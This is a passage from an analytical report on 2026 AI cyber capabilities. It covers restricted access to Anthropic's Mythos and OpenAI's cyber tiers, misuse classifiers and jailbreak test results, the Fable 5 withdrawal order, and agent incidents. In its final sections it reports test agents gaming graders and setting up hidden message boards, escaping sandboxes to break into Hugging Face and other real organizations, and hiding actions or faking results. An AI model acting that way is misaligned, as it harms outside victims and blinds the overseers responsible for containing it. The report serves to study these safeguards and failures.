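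| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 | Mythos |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | The same |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 | The same |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers, security firms or Claude |
| Patched | 75 | Anthropic, partly through its own scans |

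People confirmed 62% of the flaws they checked as both real and serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of all 6,202 flaws would be real and serious, which is Anthropic's projection. That projection assumes the checked flaws were typical of the rest. If the same rate applied to the partners' 10,000, about 6,200 would be real and serious, but partners may have checked their findings before reporting them.

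Maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 2% of the projected total. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to 281 projects, of which 97, or about 6%, were confirmed as patched.

Anthropic gave three reasons why few of the reported flaws had been patched. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count of patched flaws is probably too low. The third, more worrying reason is that many maintainers are volunteers who were already overloaded with poor bug reports written by AI. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. Users of Claude Security,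 a scanning tool based on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also called the data fishy because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details.

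The low number of patches is easier to explain than he suggests, since most of the 90 days had probably not run out. His complaint about trust is stronger. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April. But a hash doesn't show outsiders today whether a flaw is real or serious, and the firms that checked the findings were working with Anthropic.

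Finding flaws faster than people can fix them also creates a new danger, because someone could steal the list of unfixed flaws. In May, Anthropic had a list of another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. A thief would not need Mythos to find those flaws, so the list needs protection much as the model's weights do.

### The unauthorized access in April

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, on 21 April, citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group had used the model regularly since gaining access, though not for cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Kachwala,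 2026).

The weak point appears to have been access control at one of Anthropic's suppliers. One member of the group worked for a contractor, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. Vetting the Glasswing partners could not have prevented this, because the group did not get access as a customer. The testers who reached Anthropic's business systems in October also did so through other companies' software.

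Detection seems to have failed too, since the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The next day, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating and said it had found no breach beyond the supplier's environment and no compromise of its own systems (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The group had not needed to go beyond that environment to use Mythos.

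David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if 3,000 people each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Every organization Anthropic adds can fix more software but also makes a leak more likely. Lindner also concluded that China must already have access, which is a guess.

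The episode was less serious than a theft of weights. The reports describe people using Mythos on computers that Anthropic or its supplier controlled, so Anthropic could still shut them out once it knew. Restricted access can therefore still work despite an occasional leak, if somebody notices it quickly. This group had access for two weeks, long enough for one with worse intentions to have found many flaws.

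### How OpenAI divides access

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It described its aim as "democratized access". Individuals could verify their identity online, and researchers who needed the most permissive abilities could apply for an invite-only tier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

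GPT-5.5 had three levels of access. Everyone could use the ordinary model to review and patch code. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, so they could analyse malicious software or confirm flaws. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for authorized attacks and exploit writing, required stronger verification and extra account controls (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*).

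In August OpenAI reorganized access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. It had just delayed GPT-6 Astra, a more capable general model, after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. The rules that OpenAI had in force at the end of November depend on both the tier and the model:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
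| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only customers approved earlier |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

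A defender with Blue approval therefore gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, but usually gets the same refusals from Astra as any other customer. This is a sensible way to limit risk, because someone misusing Astra could do more damage. But approval at the lower tier becomes less useful with each more capable model. OpenAI is phasing out GPT-5.5-Cyber and will remove it from its service for software developers in February 2027.

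Individuals cannot apply for Red, so by late 2026 an independent researcher generally could not get relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's strongest cyber model, but could get them on Anthropic's through Defense Access. In April, OpenAI had offered individuals broader access than Anthropic.

Both companies warn approved users that safeguards may still block legitimate work. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Each refusal uses up some of the time that restricted access is supposed to give defenders.

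### Who is left out, and who decides

Small open-source projects had the least to gain from the first version of Glasswing. Their maintainers could apply for Mythos through a separate programme, but most were more likely to receive reports of bugs it had found than to use it. Many maintainers need time and money more than a better model. Anthropic has since begun a grant scheme that includes money for patching flaws (SecurityWeek), which addresses the shortage of time and money more directly than wider access would.

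Small companies also face attackers who may soon have similar tools, and most lack a security team that could pass the checks. One reply is that they don't need to use the model themselves, because when Microsoft fixes Windows, all its customers benefit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company is also building Mythos into existing security tools to help hospitals and utilities, among others. Both approaches help with widely used software but do much less for a program written for a single hospital.

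Independent researchers can now apply to both companies, but not for the tiers that allow authorized attacks. A small testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. These requirements exclude talented newcomers with no record. It is hard to see how Anthropic could admit them safely, because an attacker could pose as one.

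Organizations outside the US also risk losing access for political reasons. All the named launch partners were American. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA lost its access in June after a US export order, while Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept the preview version. A European agency that plans its defences around an American model has to allow for losing access.

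A broader objection is that a private company should not decide which organizations get to protect themselves first. The choice also affects competition, because early access gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, an advantage over rivals that Anthropic left out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sell access to Mythos through their cloud services.

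Anthropic's main reply is that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Someone had to choose who got access first, and Anthropic could at least start with software that very many people rely on. That is a good defence of the emergency list in April, when waiting for an ideal process would have used up the head start, but it is a weaker defence of a permanent arrangement.

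The criteria published in October were an improvement because applicants can now see what they have to prove. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges the new application too. OpenAI also judges each application itself, and one of its criteria, how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, leaves a lot of room for discretion.

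At the launch in April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over the work. Such a body could hear appeals and would have less reason to favour a developer's customers. It would need technical staff and access to secret information about threats, and foreign applicants would trust it only if the US government could not overrule it. So far, however, Anthropic works with the US government on every application to its most sensitive tier.

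## Claude Fable 5, its misuse filters and the order to withdraw it

In June 2026 Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Anthropic can vet a few hundred organizations but not everyone who uses Claude, so it relied mainly on filters to stop dangerous requests. It confirmed at the launch that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's filters would therefore have much the same tool that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, apparently because researchers had found a way past some of the filters.

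### From request to answer

Before a model has any users, developers can filter some dangerous material out of its training data, and they train it to refuse dangerous requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives two reasons why filtering the data is not enough: the same biology can help someone develop a vaccine or modify a pathogen, and a model may work out dangerous facts by combining harmless ones.

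Once the model is in service, a request goes through several steps:

1. An input classifier reads the request and scores it for harm. If the score is above a set threshold, the model does not answer.
2. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training.
3. If the model answers, an output classifier scores the text as it appears and cuts it off if the score rises too high. Users can start reading straight away, because the classifier does not have to wait for the full answer.
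4. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user.
5. Anthropic keeps the conversation for 30 days, so that it can look for jailbreaks that worked and shut them down.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes the classifier's false alarms less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifier still gets an answer, though probably a worse one. The service uses the fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The fallback is only as safe as Opus 4.8, since an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

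Monitoring can limit how long a jailbreak stays useful, though it cannot prevent the first dangerous answer. It also deters some customers, who do not want a supplier to keep their data. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, help developers find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic ran one before it launched Fable 5 and opened another afterwards.

A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do only one thing it should refuse, whereas a universal one comes close to removing the safeguards in a whole field, such as biological weapons. Developers put most of their effort into preventing universal jailbreaks, and most of the tests described below are meant to find them.

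### The price of a stricter filter

A filter can fail by missing an attack or by stopping an innocent user, and it also uses computing power. Harmful requests are so rare that even a very accurate filter mostly stops innocent users. Suppose one request in a million is a serious attempt to build a weapon, and the filter flags 0.05% of all requests. It will flag 500 requests in that million, and even if it catches the dangerous one, the other 499 will be harmless.

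Anthropic staff measured this trade-off in two studies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. For example, it permitted explaining high-school chemistry but forbade explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The team used a language model to write many examples of both kinds, had them translated and reworded, and trained its classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, developers can amend the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

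The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

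An engineering mistake, not a fault in the classifiers, explained one apparent success. The service kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Developers can miss a fault like this if they test each layer separately, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum also describes testing the layers together.

The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, but most weapons projects need many steps to go right. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the filters could make a long project far harder for a novice. The argument applies less to an expert who needs help with only one step.

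The team then built a cheaper version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The bounty hunters had attacked the prototype, not this version, so the best evidence of strength came from a different system than the best evidence of low refusals and running costs. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

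The study also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of questions from the bounty programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards. Refusal training did very little against people determined to get around it, lowering the rate to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

### The 2026 filters

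*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, tested on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question because some answers look harmless on their own. The exchange classifier found more attacks but used 50% more compute.

To save compute, the system screens every exchange with a quick check and sends only suspicious ones to a second, more compute-intensive check. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

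| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

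The saving in compute is the best-supported result. The final version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model, assuming the previous generation added about a quarter, as the 2025 system did. Expense is now a much weaker reason for developers to leave such filters out.

The gain in strength is less certain, because it depends on very few successful jailbreaks. One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand (95% interval), which is higher than the previous generation's measured rate of 0.019. Compared with the previous generation's rate of 0.073% in the paper's own table, refusals fell by about a third, to 0.05%. The paper instead compares the new rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the fall look larger.

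Refusals affect some users more than others. In the 2025 study, they rose more for questions about chemistry, and in the 2026 study, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. A working chemist will therefore trigger the filter much more often than average.

Combining the probe with the separate classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores overlapped less with the classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's finding that two language models acting as judges tend to miss the same cases.

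Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They had found none in the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. So when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, this shows that the filter is hard to beat, but a well-equipped attacker may still succeed.

### What outside testers find

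Independent tests support both parts of that conclusion. In December 2025 the UK government summarized two years of work by AISI, which had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, Computer Weekly reported. Researchers have also defeated layered filters one layer at a time.

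Testing models is becoming harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognize when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the developer may not add the filter the model needs.

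The most useful comparison between companies comes from the research organization FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the main models of four developers in June and July. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a stock of common components, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five fields.

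| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one field. Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but did no better in the other four fields. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5's filters block a request, also had no universal jailbreaks.

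The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes people found in a sample, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The graders also did not check whether the answers were correct.

Fable 5's two zeros are encouraging but cover only the easier attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's answers, which they say can work particularly well against the best-protected models. The common components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If one combination in a million worked, about 100 would work, and a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss them all. Fable 5 was tested in the week of 13 July, so the results do not cover the version that the government had ordered Anthropic to restrict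 in June. FAR.AI also has some connection with Anthropic, having tested earlier versions of the company's classifiers.

Public safety depends more on the widely available model with the weakest safeguards than on the average model. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Gemini or Grok, so Anthropic's filters mainly prevent misuse of abilities that Claude has and its rivals lack. Timm and colleagues point out that developers with weaker safeguards could fix much of this problem with methods that others have already published.

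### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. It now considered its filters strong enough. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, partly by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's own testers and others from the US government, AISI and private organizations had attacked the filters for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

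The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, such as some requests to look for flaws in code. It called these requests a safety margin, and made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. The margin is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only harmless material.

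A wide margin blocks more legitimate requests when defenders and attackers ask for the same things. The 2026 weapons filter stopped 0.05% of requests to Sonnet 4.5, while Fable 5's classifiers could interrupt up to 5% of sessions. A session contains many requests, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a broad cyberattack filter interrupts users much more than a weapons filter does.

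Users complained immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, told readers that losing access to leading models in an "under the table fashion" was appalling. Part of the anger was about a filter that, without notice, changed Fable 5's answers when Anthropic suspected distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized within days and said it would openly send such requests to Opus 4.8.

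Anthropic was right to give up the hidden filter, even though a visible one is easier to probe because an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has failed. With a hidden filter, a researcher who unknowingly receives altered answers may publish false results, and a user wrongly suspected of distillation doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

Even visible filters that make a model safer to release can obstruct safety research. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or fell back to Opus 4.8 to answer them. The fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, was 100%.

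### The order on 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Citing national security powers, the government told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

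Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way past some of the safeguards and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order came after the government learned of the report.

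Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 was still limited to vetted US organizations, according to The Tech Portal, so foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer.

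Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier had been trained on that technique, so the figure is little evidence of how well it would block a new one. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts with the same technique are unlikely to be fully independent, though, and monitoring should detect an account with dozens of blocked requests. Anthropic added that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

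The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that it would reduce these errors over time.

### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took no capability away from an attacker who had any of those models.

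These results call for some caution because Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. In its 12 June statement, it described the discovery of minor, already known flaws but did not mention the exploit. However, Amazon took part in the review, and Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Those researchers had little reason to favor a company that their own government had just restricted.

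The comparison with other models also does not address part of the government's apparent concern. Officials could accept that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing dangerous and still worry that the same method would work on more dangerous requests, and nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell that Friday evening whether it would. Only the filters kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and someone had got past part of them within three days.

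Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin. This is plausible, because people should find minor jailbreaks first when the margin is wide. But Anthropic decides where the margin ends, so outsiders need to test the claim by trying the same method on tasks that only Mythos can do. A pause of a few days for that test would have been reasonable, but nineteen days is harder to justify, especially since the eventual fix caused more errors for legitimate programmers and mainly blocked behaviour that other models still offered.

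The form of the order is harder to defend than the concern behind it. A user's nationality is a poor guide to whether they will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a German hospital lost access. The order also covered Mythos 5, a model with fewer filters that was available to vetted defenders. A way past Fable 5's filters is no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. The government may have had other reasons for including it, but Anthropic says the letter did not give any.

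Export controls at least work quickly, and the shutdown showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. The next order might disrupt Americans less and everyone else more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that companies now need to consider checking users' nationality. Once such checks exist, a government can cut off foreigners without angering its own citizens, which makes another order easier to issue.

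Anthropic also warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. AISI's results support this, since it found a way past every system it tested. A workable rule has to distinguish jailbreaks by how much harm they could do.

### Grading the next jailbreak

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

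- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. The most severe grade would cover cases such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed such a case. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of key channels for jailbreak reports and promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

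A shared scale would have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about jailbreak severity and had no agreed way to settle the dispute. But the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models or access to them, so they benefit if most jailbreaks receive low scores. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would need someone other than the developer to score jailbreaks, or at least check the scores.

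Anthropic has since made its rules more specific. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company now sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk uses that could serve attack or defence, low-risk uses of the same kind, and harmless uses. Fable 5 blocks the first two groups, which include ransomware and authorized practice attacks. Fable 5's successor came out on 1 September in the same two forms, one with filters for the public and one with fewer filters for approved users, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

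The first point on the proposed scale may cause trouble later because it compares a jailbroken model with tools that are already available, including rival models. Each time a developer releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 will receive a lower score, even though it can do just as much damage. Also comparing jailbreaks with a fixed list of dangerous abilities would show when the whole industry was becoming less safe.

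## The Hugging Face break-in and the containment of AI agents

Vetting and filters are aimed at customers, so developers rely mainly on containment to stop an AI agent that exceeds its instructions inside their own systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past their containment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

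### The attack in outline

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

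Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. They set up a hidden message board, gained access to the internet and looked for solutions on other companies' sites, including Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face (Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*).

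Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other systems. They went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they predicted in their written reasoning that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. In some of this reasoning, they also described the attack as probably unauthorized. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account of the break-in told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. That is some evidence against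 malice, but the intrusion was still serious for Hugging Face.

### What failed and who noticed

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The company's technical report gives the dates:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | Leaders of the later incident response did not grasp the significance |
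| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
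| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | Credentials in its files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and began containment |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents first exploited the internal service to reach the internet. It had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked, a detail that *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes from OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

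Luck probably shortened the delay. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received that alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the break-in, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

The barriers separating the agents from the internet and from each other failed together because both depended on the same internal service, which supplied software packages to the sandboxes. The agents got past both by misusing that service. The misuse classifiers could not help because they were off. Testing a model's full abilities may require turning them off, but the nuclear rule against running a plant with one level of defence missing suggests that the other levels should then be much stronger than usual.

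Poor containment in May and June may also have made the models less restrained. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then rewarded it. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased during that run. Flaws in a sandbox can therefore do lasting damage, because a model rewarded for exploiting them during training may look for others later.

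### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 cyber tests, starting on 23 July. Anthropic halted such tests later that day after finding signs that Claude models had reached the internet. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the review found six test runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had broken into systems belonging to three real organizations.

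In the most serious case, the fictional target of an exercise shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded in about an hour. A research model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company. Anthropic said the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In one run, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

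Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a mistake in the test set-up prevented it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times. Then it found a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model reached its text limit. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases (Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

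Meta has also disclosed that its models accessed real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The evidence about Google comes from a wider METR study, published in May, to which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents escaped a sandbox or hid what they had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the incidents involved all the major developers. Most were probably much less serious than the July attack, since METR also counted faked results.

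### Was there a common cause?

Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, operated the environment in which Anthropic's first three incidents happened, and the fourth used the same route to the internet as one of those three. Misconfigurations at Irregular also led to incidents at Meta and OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

When several developers use the same contractor, one mistake by the contractor can expose all of them at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a given test system is wrongly connected to the internet. If three developers each build their own system, the chance that all three have the fault is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. If they all use one contractor's system, it is 5%. The average number of affected developers is the same either way, though a specialist contractor may well make fewer mistakes than three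 developers working alone.

OpenAI said, however, that the incidents involving Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The technical causes also differed. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to get through a barrier, whereas Anthropic's models mostly used a connection that people had left open by mistake. Better configuration would have prevented most of Anthropic's cases but not OpenAI's.

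The more convincing common cause is the way developers run these tests. They take a model that is good at hacking, tell it to attack something, turn off or reduce its safeguards, and rely on the test network to contain it. Impossible tasks make this worse. The Hugging Face attack grew mainly out of tasks that no model had solved, and in two of Anthropic's four cases the model couldn't reach its target. The January case suggests that giving agents a simple way to report that a task is impossible and stop might have prevented some of the damage.

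Both companies were also weak at detection. They recorded what their agents did, but nobody examined the records carefully enough at the time. Once Anthropic had a reason to look, it found signs of trouble in less than a day, but by then the oldest case had gone unnoticed for about six months.

### What OpenAI changed

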